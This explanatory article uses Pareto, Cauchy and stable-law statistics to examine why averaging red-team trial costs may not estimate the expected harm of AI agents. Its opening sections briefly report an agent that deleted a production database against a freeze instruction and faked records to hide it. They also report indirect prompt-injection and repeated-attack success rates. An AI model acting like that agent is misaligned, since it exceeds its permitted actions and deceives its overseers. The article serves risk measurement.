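# Heavy-tailed AI harm: when average incident cost has no limit, and what red-team trials can say about expected harm

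## What is an expected harm, and when does averaging find it?

The expected harm of an AI system is the average cost of the damage it does, with each possible cost weighted by its probability. Insurers, bank supervisors and safety engineers use such averages because a single figure in dollars per use lets them set a price, hold a reserve or compare two designs. The usual way to estimate the figure is to average the costs of observed cases. This works only if the distribution of costs has a finite mean, and some distributions commonly used to model large losses do not have one.

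Suppose a developer is about to release an agent, an AI model that acts through software tools (sending messages, editing files, moving money). The developer runs 5,000 trials, finds 40 failures, and calculates that they would have cost customers $200,000 in total, an average of $40 per trial. This average is also the failure rate, 0.8%, multiplied by the average cost of a failure, $5,000. The developer would like to believe that $40 approximates a real property of the agent, and that another 50,000 trials would bring the estimate closer to it.

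### Failure probability times severity

An incident is an event in which a system's behaviour does damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, describes one in which a Replit coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, and faked about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. Severity is the cost of one incident, given that it happens, in money or another unit that can be added up. Expected harm is the probability-weighted average cost of one use, one trial or one incident, and the figure is of little use unless we know which.

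A red-team trial is one deliberate attempt, before or during deployment, to see whether a model misbehaves. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts, with rates for individual models between 0.5% and 8.5%. Turning these failure rates into expected harm would also require estimating how much harm each failure would cause.

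The choice of unit matters even before anyone assigns a cost to the harm. VentureBeat, reporting on Anthropic's own tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6, gives a success rate of 17.8% for a single attack on an agent that operates a graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%. For the same system, the expected cost per attempt would therefore differ greatly from the expected cost per determined attacker.

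Write p for the probability that one use ends in a failure, and X for the severity of that failure. A use costs X if it fails and nothing if it does not, so

expected harm per use = p × E[X],

where E[X] is the mean severity, taken over failures only. This is an exact identity, and it needs no assumption about how failures and costs relate, because E[X] already refers to the failures that occur.

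Versions of this product are in current use. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt one from bank regulation, where the expected loss on a loan is the probability of default times the fraction lost in a default times the amount outstanding. For an AI agent their formula reads

expected harm ≈ probability of harmful action × severity × blast radius.

Blast radius is the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that an action can reach. Severity is the magnitude of the damage times the share that nobody can recover. The recoverable share is the chance of detecting the action in time multiplied by the chance of repairing the damage once the action is detected. The probability of harmful action depends on how long the agent works alone. If each step has a hazard h, meaning the chance of a harmful action at that step, the probability of at least one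 harmful action over T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. In one simulation of a customer-service agent that takes 12 consequential steps per session, a financial hazard of 0.4% per step gives a probability of about 4.7% per session. An attack raises the hazard to 18% per step and the probability to about 91% per session.

The formula is approximate because it multiplies three separately averaged factors, which gives the right answer only if the factors do not vary together. An attack changes all three at once by making harmful actions more likely, recovery harder and the agent's reach wider. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 sessions, about 3% of them under attack. The product of the separate averages was $838 per session, while the true average loss was $1,775. They chose the parameters for illustration, so the factor of two does not measure any deployed agent. But the product should also underestimate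 the average loss in any other system whose factors rise together. A developer can avoid this error by averaging the total cost of each failure.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) do a similar calculation in dollars for the risk that a chatbot infringes copyright. They start with a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo failed in 0.6% of jailbreak attempts, which use prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. They multiply this failure rate by the share of such prompts in real traffic (about 1%), the chance that an infringement leads to litigation (about 0.2%), the yearly queries on a medium-sized platform (about 3.6 million) and a loss of $31,591 per case. After rounding each factor to a power of ten, they get an expected loss of roughly $10,000 a year, or about a third of a cent per query.

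Yu and colleagues calculated the last factor in that product by averaging the logarithms of 202 American damages awards and converting the result back into dollars. This gives a typical award, which suited their order-of-magnitude illustration, but an expected liability requires the ordinary mean, which large awards pull upward. By their figures, an award two standard deviations above the average on the logarithmic scale is about $2.9 million. If the awards followed a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithms form a bell curve), that spread would imply an ordinary mean of around $400,000, and the yearly liability would be about thirteen times larger. So the choice of average matters a good deal here, even though a log-normal distribution has a finite mean.

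Most safety testing does not grade the severity of harm. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Testers who do grade severity often use points instead of money. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. They calculated expected harm by combining how often a model complies with how usable its answers are on a scoring rubric. Their automated judge scored harm 18.4 points higher than human experts did on a 100-point scale, so they use the scores to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. Averaging points is also a problem because an answer scoring 80 need not do twice the damage of one scoring 40.

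### The law of large numbers

The developer's hope that more trials will bring the estimate closer to the truth rests on a theorem. Let X₁, X₂, … be costs drawn independently from one distribution with mean μ, and let the sample average of the first n be

X̄ₙ = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ) / n.

The law of large numbers states that if the mean is finite, in the sense that E|X| < ∞, then

X̄ₙ → μ as n → ∞, with probability 1.

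In words, with enough observations, the average observed cost gets arbitrarily close to the true mean μ and stays that close. A weaker form of the law concerns a single large sample. The chance that its average misses μ by more than a fixed margin, however small, shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

Independence often fails in practice. If every attack in the Claude Opus 4.6 test had carried its own independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would have produced at least one success about 86% of the time, yet 200 attempts reached only 78.6%. The outcomes of repeated attempts on one target are evidently correlated. Such dependence means a sample gives less information than its size suggests, but versions of the law of large numbers still hold under a fair amount of it. The lack of a finite mean is more serious, because the average then has no finite number μ to approach. As *Infinite-mean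 models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) points out, any finite list of costs has a finite average, so calculating one is no evidence that a finite mean exists.

Expected harm has two factors, failure rate and mean severity, and only the failure rate is certain to meet this condition. It is an average of zeros and ones, so its mean, p, cannot exceed 1. The law of large numbers therefore always applies to it, and enough representative trials will estimate it accurately.

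### Heavy tails and the Pareto distribution

The tail of a cost distribution is the part that describes very large costs. A distribution has a heavy tail if the exceedance probability, the chance that a cost is above a level x, falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, still have a finite mean, so we can't tell whether averaging will work just from knowing that a loss is heavy-tailed.

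The cases that matter most here are power laws, for which

P(X > x) = L(x) / x^α,

where L(x) is a factor that hardly changes when a large x is multiplied by a constant. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Far out in the tail, a tenfold rise in the cost level divides the exceedance probability by about 10^α: by 100 if α is 2, by 10 if α is 1, by only about 6 if α is 0.8.

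The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe wealth. It has a smallest possible value θ, and above that value

P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α for x ≥ θ.

Its mean is αθ/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite if α is 1 or less. The mean grows quickly as α falls towards 1. With θ = $1,000, it is $2,000 for α = 2, $11,000 for α = 1.1 and $101,000 for α = 1.01. Even a simple quantity can have an infinite mean. In Chen and Wang's example, U is a number picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and 1/U has an infinite mean because it follows a Pareto distribution with θ = 1 and α = 1.

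As a running example, suppose the severity of an agent's failures follows a Pareto distribution with θ = $1,000 and α = 0.8. The value 0.8 is only illustrative, since how heavy-tailed real AI losses are is an empirical question. The median severity is about $2,380, but the mean is infinite.

| Cost level | Chance that an incident costs more |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100% |
| $2,380 | 50% |
| $10,000 | 16% |
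| $100,000 | 2.5%, or 1 in 40 |
| $1 million | 0.4%, or 1 in 250 |
| $1 billion | 0.0016%, or 1 in 63,000 |

Under an exponential distribution with the same median, by comparison, the chance of a cost above $100,000 would be less than one in four trillion. In the Pareto example, a developer who cuts the failure rate p from 0.8% to 0.08% prevents nine in ten incidents, but the expected harm, p × E[X], is still infinite because E[X] is infinite.

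### Infinite mean, undefined mean, infinite variance

The costs in the running example are never negative, and their mean is infinite. Infinity is a definite value for the mean, even though it is useless as a price.

An undefined mean is something else, and it can arise only where outcomes run in both directions, as gains and as losses. The textbook case is the Cauchy distribution, with density

f(x) = 1 / (π(1 + x²)) for every real number x.

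The Cauchy distribution has a bell-shaped curve symmetric about a median of zero, but its tails are far heavier than the normal distribution's, with a tail index of 1. Its positive half contributes an infinite amount to the mean, and its negative half contributes an infinite amount with the opposite sign. The result of adding the two depends on how the range of integration is extended. Extending it equally far on both sides gives 0, while extending it twice as far to the right as to the left gives about 0.22. There is no reason to prefer one value over another, so mathematicians leave the mean undefined. Usage varies, and Chen and Wang call any distribution with E|X| = ∞ an infinite-mean model, a term that covers both the Cauchy and the heavy Pareto distributions, although they note that the Cauchy expectation does not exist while others are infinite.

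People also confuse both cases with a third, in which the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and squaring gives extreme values so much weight that the variance can be infinite even when the mean is finite. For a Pareto distribution, this happens when α is above 1 but no greater than 2. With θ = $1,000 and α = 1.5, the mean severity is $3,000, and the law of large numbers still applies, so the sample average converges to $3,000. Convergence may be slow, however, and the usual margin of error isn't justified because its formula assumes a finite variance.

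## Why does the average not settle when the mean is infinite or undefined?

*Tauberian Korevaar* (2022) gives Andrey Kolmogorov's 1933 version of the law of large numbers, which says that the average of independent costs from one distribution converges to a finite number if and only if E|X|, the expected absolute value of a cost, is finite. When the mean is infinite or undefined, E|X| is infinite, so the average cannot settle on any finite number.

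To see why, look at what one new cost does. When the nth cost arrives, the average changes by

X̄ₙ − X̄ₙ₋₁ = (Xₙ − X̄ₙ₋₁) / n.

The average can settle only if Xₙ/n, the nth cost divided by n, shrinks to zero, so the nth cost must eventually stop exceeding, for example, $1,000 × n. The expected number of costs that exceed this threshold is the sum of P(X > $1,000 × n) over all n. For non-negative costs, that sum is finite if the mean is finite and infinite if it is not. If the sum is infinite and the costs are independent, such costs never stop occurring (the second Borel–Cantelli lemma). In the running example, a Pareto severity with θ = $1,000 and α = 0.8, the nth cost exceeds $1,000 × n with probability n^(−0.8). We should expect about 27 such costs in the first 10,000 incidents and about 75 in the first million. Each contributes more than $1,000 to the average when it occurs.

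What the average does instead of settling depends on the distribution.

### The Cauchy average

Suppose someone stands one metre from an endless straight wall and repeatedly kicks a ball at it in random directions. The point where the ball hits, in metres to the left or right of the kicker, follows the standard Cauchy distribution. An observer who sees only the marks on the wall tries to locate the kicker by averaging their positions.

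The quickest way to find the distribution of this average is through the characteristic function, φ(t) = E[e^(itX)], where i is the square root of −1. Two distributions with the same characteristic function are identical. Adding n independent draws raises φ(t) to the nth power, and dividing the total by n replaces t with t/n, so the average of n draws has the characteristic function φ(t/n)ⁿ. For the standard Cauchy distribution φ(t) = e^(−|t|), which gives

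φ(t/n)ⁿ = (e^(−|t|/n))ⁿ = e^(−|t|).

The n cancels, so the average of n draws has exactly the same distribution as one draw. An observer who averages a million marks therefore locates the kicker no more accurately than one who looks at a single mark. A single Cauchy draw has a one-half chance of falling outside the range from −1 to 1, so the average does too, whether n is ten or ten million. About 6% of averages are more than 10 away from the centre.

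With a normal distribution, the same calculation turns e^(−t²/2) into e^(−t²/(2n)), which corresponds to a bell curve √n times narrower than the original. The distribution of the Cauchy average never narrows. Doubling the data moves the average halfway towards that of the new batch, which has the same Cauchy distribution as a single mark. Even if the first million marks average exactly zero, there is still an even chance that the first two million will average more than half a metre to one side or the other. The observer can still estimate the kicker's position from the median of the marks, which converges on it even though the average does not.

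### The Pareto average

Pareto costs are all positive, so large values on one side cannot offset large values on the other. To see what happens to their average when α is 1 or less, cap each cost at some amount M. Capped costs have a finite mean, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and their average converges to the capped mean, E[min(X, M)]. Capping never raises a cost, so the average of the original costs is at least as large as the average of the capped ones. In the long run, then, the original average cannot stay below the capped mean, whatever M we choose. For the Pareto distribution the capped mean is

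θ × ((M/θ)^(1−α) − α) / (1 − α) if α < 1, and

θ × (1 + ln(M/θ)) if α = 1.

Both expressions grow without limit as the cap M grows. In the running example, a cap of $1 million gives a capped mean of about $15,900, a cap of $1 billion about $75,200, and a cap of $1 trillion about $311,000. With probability 1, the average eventually rises above each capped mean and stays above it, so it goes to infinity as the number of incidents grows.

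The average of infinite-mean Pareto costs eventually rises above any level we name and stays there, whereas a Cauchy average has no limit, finite or infinite. Because the Pareto mean is infinite, any finite average of those costs is too low. A Cauchy average can miss the centre on either side.

The mean is finite only when the tail index α is above 1, and it is easy to misplace this threshold. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online essay, describes a fire insurer that sees claims of around N million dollars once every N^1.5 months, and concludes that its expected monthly profit is minus infinity. But if claims of that size or more occur once every N^1.5 months, the exceedance probability falls like N^(−1.5), so α is 1.5 and the expected claims are finite. The essay's conclusion would follow if the probability density fell like N^(−1.5), since α would then be 0.5, one less than the density's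 exponent.

### How fast the average grows

The capping argument shows that the Pareto average goes to infinity but not how soon. For that we need the size of the largest cost, which Clusel and Bertin (2008), in *Global fluctuations in physical systems*, derive in a few lines. The largest of n costs is below z only if all n of them are, so

P(largest ≤ z) = (1 − (θ/z)^α)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n(θ/z)^α).

The right-hand side depends on z and n only through the ratio z / (θn^(1/α)), so the largest cost is typically of order θn^(1/α). For α = 0.8 this is θn^1.25, which grows faster than the number of incidents. Increasing the number of incidents from 10,000 to 100 million multiplies the typical largest cost by 100,000. For a normal distribution, *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) gives the largest of n draws as about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so the same increase raises it only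 from roughly 4 to roughly 6.

For α below 1, the largest of n costs is of order θn^(1/α). The average is at least this cost divided by n, so it is at least of order θn^(1/α−1). It is also of no higher order, because if we cap the costs at θn^(1/α), the formula for the capped mean gives a total of about θn^(1/α)/(1 − α), which has the same order as the largest cost. At α = 0.8, the average therefore grows like n^0.25, so ten thousand times more data makes it about ten times larger.

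The table gives medians for the running example, calculated from the distribution of the largest cost and from the limiting distribution of the total.

| Incidents observed | Median largest cost | Median average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $500,000 | $15,000 |
| 10,000 | $160 million | $55,000 |
| 1 million | $50 billion | $180,000 |
| 100 million | $16 trillion | $590,000 |

No single agent could plausibly cause a loss of $16 trillion, and whether a ceiling on harm would make the average settle is a separate question. But the average in the table already climbs between 100 and 10,000 incidents, where the losses are of a size that companies do suffer.

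*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) proves that for independent Pareto costs with α ≤ 1, the average of two or more costs is more likely than a single cost to exceed any level above the minimum cost θ. For two costs with α = 1 and θ = 1, the average is at least x whenever either cost is at least d = 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. Each cost reaches d with probability 1/d, so at least one of them does so with probability 2/d − 1/d². For every x above 1, this is more than 1/x, the probability that a single cost reaches x.

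In the running example, a single incident costs more than $100,000 with probability 2.5%. The average cost of two incidents exceeds $100,000 with probability at least 2.9%, and the average of 10,000 exceeds it about a quarter of the time. If the mean were finite, the average would have the same mean as a single cost, so it could not be more likely than a single cost to exceed every threshold.

For an insurer, the result reverses the usual case for pooling. Chen and colleagues explain that sharing such losses makes each bill smaller but more frequent, and that the net effect is a higher chance of exceeding any given reserve. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes an extension of the result, in which spreading the weights more evenly across the losses raises that chance further.

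### The share of the largest loss

When α is below 1, the largest cost and the total grow at the same rate, so one incident keeps a substantial share of the total however many incidents there are. Nguyen (2018), in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*, traces the study of this share to D. A. Darling, who in 1952 treated the extreme case of a tail index of zero. For α between 0 and 1 the result is

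E[total / largest] → 1 / (1 − α) as n → ∞.

The formula follows from comparing the other costs with the largest, m. Each of the others is a draw from the Pareto distribution restricted to values below m, with a mean of about θ^α m^(1−α) × α/(1 − α). Their sum is therefore about m × n(θ/m)^α × α/(1 − α). By the formula for P(largest ≤ z), n(θ/m)^α follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 for large n, so the other costs add up, on average, to α/(1 − α) times the largest. Including the largest itself adds 1, which gives 1/(1 − α).

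At α = 0.8, the expected ratio of the total cost to the largest incident's cost is 5. All the other incidents together cost on average four times as much as the largest, whether there are ten thousand incidents or a billion, so the largest makes up, on average, at least a fifth of the total. At α = 0.5 the ratio is 2, and one incident is typically about as large as all the others combined. *Theory of Financial Risk* puts the ratio of the largest value to the second largest at about 2^(1/α), or 2.4 at α = 0.8.

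Nguyen cites G. L. O'Brien's 1980 theorem that, for non-negative costs, the largest cost's share of the total shrinks to zero with probability 1 if and only if the mean is finite. When the mean is infinite, the average cost in a test campaign therefore depends heavily on the single worst incident. Two equally careful teams could report very different averages because one happened to hit a worse case.

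### The borderline case: the St Petersburg game

At α = 1 the mean is infinite, though it is finite for any larger α. The standard example is a gambling puzzle about 300 years old. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2^k dollars if that takes k tosses. A payoff of 2^k has probability 2^(−k), so each possible value of k adds $1 to the expected payoff. Because k has no upper limit, the expected payoff is infinite, yet Chen and Wang remark that few people would pay more than $20 to play.

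William Feller showed that the average payoff nevertheless grows at a predictable rate. Kern and Wedrich (2013), in *The dimension of the St. Petersburg game*, give his result as

Sₙ / (n log₂ n) → 1 in probability,

where Sₙ is the total payoff from n games. The average payoff is thus about log₂ n dollars: roughly $10 after a thousand games, $20 after a million and $30 after a billion.

The proof again removes the largest payoffs, this time those above n log₂ n. The chance that any of the n games pays more than this is at most 2/log₂ n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. About log₂ n possible payoffs remain below the cut-off, and each contributes $1 to the mean, so the mean of a game without the removed payoffs is about log₂ n. The standard deviation of the average over n such games is at most √(2 log₂ n), which becomes negligible compared with log₂ n. So for large n the average is very likely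 to be within a few per cent of log₂ n.

Feller's law gives a fair entrance fee of a sort, but the fee per game rises with the number of games the player agrees to play. An insurer pricing this way would have to charge more per use for a million uses than for a thousand. *Generalized St. Petersburg games revisited* (2015) extends the law to unfair coins. For Pareto costs with α = 1, the average grows like θ ln n, so a ten-thousandfold increase in data, from 10,000 incidents to 100 million, only doubles it. At α = 0.8, a ten-thousandfold increase multiplies the average by ten.

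Convergence in probability means that at any one large n, the ratio of Sₙ to n log₂ n is probably close to 1. But a single player who keeps going will never stop seeing payoffs larger than any fixed multiple of n log₂ n, because the probability of such a payoff in game n falls only like 1/(n log n), and these probabilities sum to infinity. The player's running ratio therefore keeps jumping far above 1, though more and more rarely. The gap between the average and log₂ n does not close either. Kern and Wedrich cite a theorem of Anders Martin-Löf that along n = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, this gap approaches a fixed distribution with nonzero spread. Other sequences of n lead to other limiting distributions.

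### Stable laws in place of the bell curve

The ordinary way to attach a margin of error to an average relies on the central limit theorem. If the variance is finite, the total of n independent draws, after we subtract nμ and divide by σ√n, approaches a normal distribution (σ is the standard deviation of one draw). For a power law with α below 2 the variance is infinite and the theorem fails. A generalised version replaces it: for suitable constants aₙ and bₙ,

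(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ − aₙ) / bₙ

approaches a stable law with index α, and for a pure power-law tail bₙ is of order n^(1/α).

A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws from it has the same shape as a single draw, apart from a shift and a change of scale. The normal distribution is stable with index 2, and the Cauchy is stable with index 1, which is why averaging Cauchy draws left the distribution unchanged. Only stable distributions can be limits of shifted and rescaled sums of independent draws from a single distribution. When all the costs are positive and α is below 2, the limit has a heavy tail only on the right, as *Condensation for random variables conditioned by the value of their sum* (2018) sets out.

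Dividing the total by n gives the average, whose spread is of order n^(1/α−1). The average settles only if that exponent is negative. With a finite variance the exponent is −1/2, the familiar rate. At α = 1.5 it is −1/3, so the average still converges, but more slowly. At α = 1 it is zero, so the spread stays the same as n grows. At α = 0.8 it is +1/4, so the spread grows with n.

The Lévy distribution, a one-sided stable law with index 1/2, is an extreme case. The total of n draws from it has the same distribution as n² times one draw, so the average of 100 draws has the same distribution as 100 times a single draw.

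For the running example, the stable limit implies that half of all samples of 10,000 incidents have averages between about $38,000 and $99,000. For samples of 100 million, the range is about $420,000 to $1 million. The averages of the larger samples are typically higher and more spread out in dollars, and the spread does not shrink even as a proportion of the typical average.

### When gains and losses both have infinite expectation

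The capping argument works because all the costs are positive, so no gains offset them. When outcomes include both costs and gains, a gain counts as a negative cost. If only the costs have infinite expectation, the average still goes to plus infinity, because the gains reduce it by only a finite amount in the limit.

If both expectations are infinite, the average has three possible behaviours, which Harry Kesten, a probabilist at Cornell University, identified. As Alsmeyer and Buckmann (2016), in *Fluctuation theory for Markov random walks*, state his theorem, exactly one of the following holds with probability 1:

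- the average goes to plus infinity;
- the average goes to minus infinity;
- the average swings forever, rising above every positive level and falling below every negative one.

There is no fourth possibility in which the average keeps moving forever within a bounded range. The Cauchy distribution is symmetric, so its average cannot tend to one infinity rather than the other and must swing between ever larger positive and negative values.

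K. B. Erickson's test determines which behaviour occurs. For a gain of size g, the test divides g by the mean of the costs after each cost is capped at g. If the expected value of this ratio over all gains is finite, the average cost goes to plus infinity. Swapping gains and costs gives the test for minus infinity, and if both expected values are infinite, the average swings. For pure power laws with indices below 1, the heavier tail determines the direction. If costs have a tail index of 0.6 and gains have one of 0.8, the average cost goes to plus infinity although the expected gain is also infinite. If the two indices are equal, the average swings, even if a typical cost is a hundred times larger than a typical gain.

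Kesten also studied the finite values to which a swinging average can return. Grimmett (2020), in *Harry Kesten's work in probability theory*, reports that for any closed set of real numbers, together with plus and minus infinity, some distribution has an average that keeps coming back arbitrarily close to every member of that set and to nothing else. For example, the average of one such distribution keeps returning close to 7 and to no other finite number. This distribution has no mean, though an observer might well take 7 for its mean.

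### What an observer sees

A running average of heavy-tailed costs declines gently most of the time, so it looks less erratic than these theorems might suggest. A non-random sequence devised by Hugo Steinhaus, which Kern and Wedrich also study, shows this pattern. It begins 2, 4, 2, 8, 2, 4, 2, 16, and its nth term is twice the largest power of 2 that divides n. Each payoff of the St Petersburg game appears in the sequence with a long-run frequency exactly equal to its probability in the game. The running average is 21 after 524,288 terms. Over the next half a million terms it falls to 20.0, with some smaller jumps on the way. Term 1,048,576, which is about 2.1 million, then raises the average to 22.

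With random costs, the average follows the same sawtooth pattern, but the jumps vary in size and timing. Suppose a simulation of the running example has reached 10,000 incidents and an average of $55,000, the median in the table. About 96% of new incidents will cost less than that and lower the average. The rest will raise it, sometimes by a lot.

The declines can last a long time. If costs are independent and come from one continuous distribution, the largest of the first 2n is equally likely to fall in the first half or the second. A developer who doubles the data therefore has an even chance of seeing no new record, in which case the old record's contribution to the average halves. Even with ten times as much data, the chance of no new record is one in ten. During such a stretch the average may drift down and flatten out, much as it would if it were converging to a finite mean.

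The usual margin of error can make the average look as if it is converging when it is not. Its formula divides the sample standard deviation by √n, and the standard deviation, like the average, depends mostly on the largest cost. Squaring a Pareto cost halves its tail index, so at α = 0.8 the squared costs have an index of 0.4, and the largest supplies on average at least 60% of their sum. Until another very large cost arrives, that sum hardly changes, and the calculated margin of error shrinks roughly like 1/n, compared with 1/√n for well-behaved data. The average can therefore appear, just before a jump, to be converging faster than an average of well-behaved costs would.

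## Do AI harms follow the Pareto case or the Cauchy case?

If the costs of AI incidents have no finite mean, they follow the Pareto case. Costs are never negative, so no other cost can offset a very large one, and the average cannot swing between plus and minus infinity as a Cauchy average does. The Cauchy case requires a quantity with heavy tails in both directions, which developers calculate mostly when they compare one model with another.

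### Harms net of benefits

Net benefit, meaning benefits minus harms, can be positive or negative, but this alone does not produce the Cauchy case. Suppose the agent in the running example (Pareto severity, θ = $1,000, α = 0.8) fails in 0.8% of uses, and each use is worth $200 to the customer on average. After 10,000 uses, the median average cost is about $110 per use, so the typical net benefit is about $90 per use. After a million uses, the median average cost is about $420 per use, so the typical result is a net loss. As the number of uses grows, the average net benefit goes to minus infinity, because the average benefit stays near $200 per use while the average cost grows without limit.

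The net benefit would have an undefined mean only if the benefits also had an infinite mean. Chen and Wang cite research that found tail indices below 1 for the financial returns from some technological innovations, and an AI system that searches for new drugs might have benefits with tails this heavy. An agent that answers customers' questions probably does not, since one answer can hardly be worth more than the customer's business.

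Even then, power-law benefits and harms would make the average swing only if both had the same tail index, according to the test introduced in *The strong law of large numbers when the mean is undefined* (Erickson, 1973).

### Differences between two models

A developer may compare the safety of two models by subtracting one model's average cost from the other's. If the costs are independent and both have infinite means, the positive and negative parts of their difference both have infinite expectation, so the mean of the difference is undefined.

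Pareto costs with α = 1 give the textbook Cauchy case. For two identical models, the difference between their average incident costs approaches a Cauchy distribution whose spread does not depend on the number of incidents. With θ = $1,000, the averages differ by more than about $3,100 in half of all such comparisons, whether each model has ten thousand incidents or a billion. At α = 0.8, the typical gap grows in proportion to n^0.25, where n is the number of incidents per model.

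If the tail indices are equal, the averaged difference between the models never stops changing sign. *Persistent random walks* (2015) notes that the position of a random walk without a mean depends mainly on its last big jumps. The models' ranking therefore depends mostly on which one had the worst incident.

Comparing two models' averages still has some value, even though the difference between them never stops changing sign. Suppose model B fails twice as often as model A, both have the severity distribution of the running example, and both go through the same large number of trials. The stable law for the totals implies a chance of about 18% that A, the safer model, shows the higher average. If B fails ten times as often, the chance is about 2.5%. These chances stay the same however many trials the developer adds, whereas with finite means they would fall toward zero.

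If two models have different tail indices, the one with the heavier tail eventually has the higher average loss, though perhaps only after too many trials to matter in practice. Suppose model A has α = 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.08%, and model B has α = 0.8 and a failure rate of 0.8%. Model A has the heavier tail, but it is more likely than model B to exceed a given loss only if that loss is above $10 trillion. A developer would need to run more than ten billion trials before losses of that size became likely.

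These results also assume that the two models' costs are independent. If the developer runs both models on the same tasks, and large losses depend mostly on the task, the difference between their costs may have a finite mean even though neither cost does. For example, if both agents would delete the same database but one would also cause $500 of extra cleanup, their costs differ by $500 however valuable the database was.

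### Ratios

Ratios can have an undefined mean even when nothing in them is heavy-tailed. The ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero follows a Cauchy distribution exactly. More generally, let N be a numerator with a finite mean size E|N|, and let D be an independent denominator whose density at zero is f(0). The ratio exceeds a large x in size when |D| is smaller than |N|/x, so

P(|N/D| > x) ≈ 2 f(0) E|N| / x.

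This is a power law with α = 1. If D can be positive or negative, the mean of the ratio is generally undefined. If D is always positive, as in Chen and Wang's example 1/U, a positive ratio has an infinite mean and follows the Pareto case.

Suppose a developer installs a safeguard at many customers and, for each one, divides the change in incident costs by the change in hours of work saved. If the safeguard makes little difference to the hours, some denominators will be close to zero, which will make a few ratios enormous. The average of the ratios will not settle, even if no incident at any customer costs more than $100. Dividing the total change in cost by the total change in hours avoids the problem, provided that the hours do change on average. The problem can also be too small to matter in practice. If the denominator is normal and its mean is five standard deviations from zero, f(0)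 in the formula is so small that the effect would rarely be noticeable, although the mean is still formally undefined.

### What a lower failure rate changes

If a trial fails with probability p and the severity is Pareto, then for x ≥ θ

P(cost > x) = p(θ/x)^α.

The factor p lowers the whole tail but doesn't change α, so if α ≤ 1, the expected harm per trial is infinite for any p above 0.

The average that a developer would see in a fixed number of trials is a different matter. In n trials there are about np failures. For α below 1, their total cost is of order θ(np)^(1/α), so the average cost per trial is of order

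θ × p^(1/α) × n^(1/α − 1).

With n fixed, the typical average is proportional to p^(1/α). At α = 0.8 the exponent is 1.25, so cutting the failure probability p a hundredfold cuts the typical average about 316-fold. A factor of 100 comes from having fewer failures. The remaining factor of about 3.2 arises because the worst failure in a smaller set is usually less severe, which lowers the average harm per failure.

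The table shows this for a million trials of the running example.

| Failure probability | Expected failures | Median largest cost | Median average cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8,000 | $120 million | $420 |
| 0.08% | 800 | $6.7 million | $22 |
| 0.008% | 80 | $380,000 | $1.10 |

From the top row to the bottom, the median largest cost falls 316-fold. The median average falls slightly more, about 380-fold, because its formula is exact only in the limit of many failures. The chance of at least one loss above $1 billion falls from about 12% to 0.13%.

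The least safe agent's average typically reaches $420 after a million trials. The safest agent's average would also keep climbing with more trials, but it would need roughly ten billion times as many to reach that amount. Safety work therefore matters a great deal over any realistic period, even though it does not change the expected cost.

This calculation assumes that safety work prevents cheap and costly failures in equal proportion. If the developer of the agent in the top row instead prevented every failure that would cost less than $100,000, and no others, this would remove 97.5% of all failures but lower the typical average by only about 12%. Preventing the same share of failures at random would lower it more than a hundredfold.

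### Shared flaws

So far we have assumed that incidents are independent draws from one distribution. This is unlikely to hold for deployed AI systems. Copies of one model share its flaws, so their incidents are probably not independent, and the distribution probably shifts as models and their uses change.

Failures are correlated even between different models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that language models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which AI coding agents wrote 48 programs to one specification. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, but the programs still had substantial failures in common.

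Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the correlation among seven models that made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its value, and studied what was left. If the remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average over N models is

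(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The second term does not shrink as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimated it at 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021), and found higher correlations between more capable models. Trading decisions and wrong answers are not dollar losses, but losses are unlikely to be independent when the behaviour behind them is correlated.

The argument from the sign of costs doesn't assume that incidents are independent, because an average of non-negative numbers can't be negative, however the numbers are related. The claim that a single use has infinite expected harm doesn't assume independence either. But whether the average grows without limit depends on how incidents are related.

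In the extreme case, 10,000 copies of an agent hit the same flaw and each causes the same loss. The average loss then stays the same after the first incident, even though the mean is infinite. In the running example, the median of this average is $2,380, compared with $55,000 for 10,000 independent incidents. A less extreme version may be common. If each model version has its own flaws, and the costs of those flaws have a finite mean, the average for one version will settle. The mean across all the versions a developer might have released can still be infinite, and more data on one version will not help detect this.

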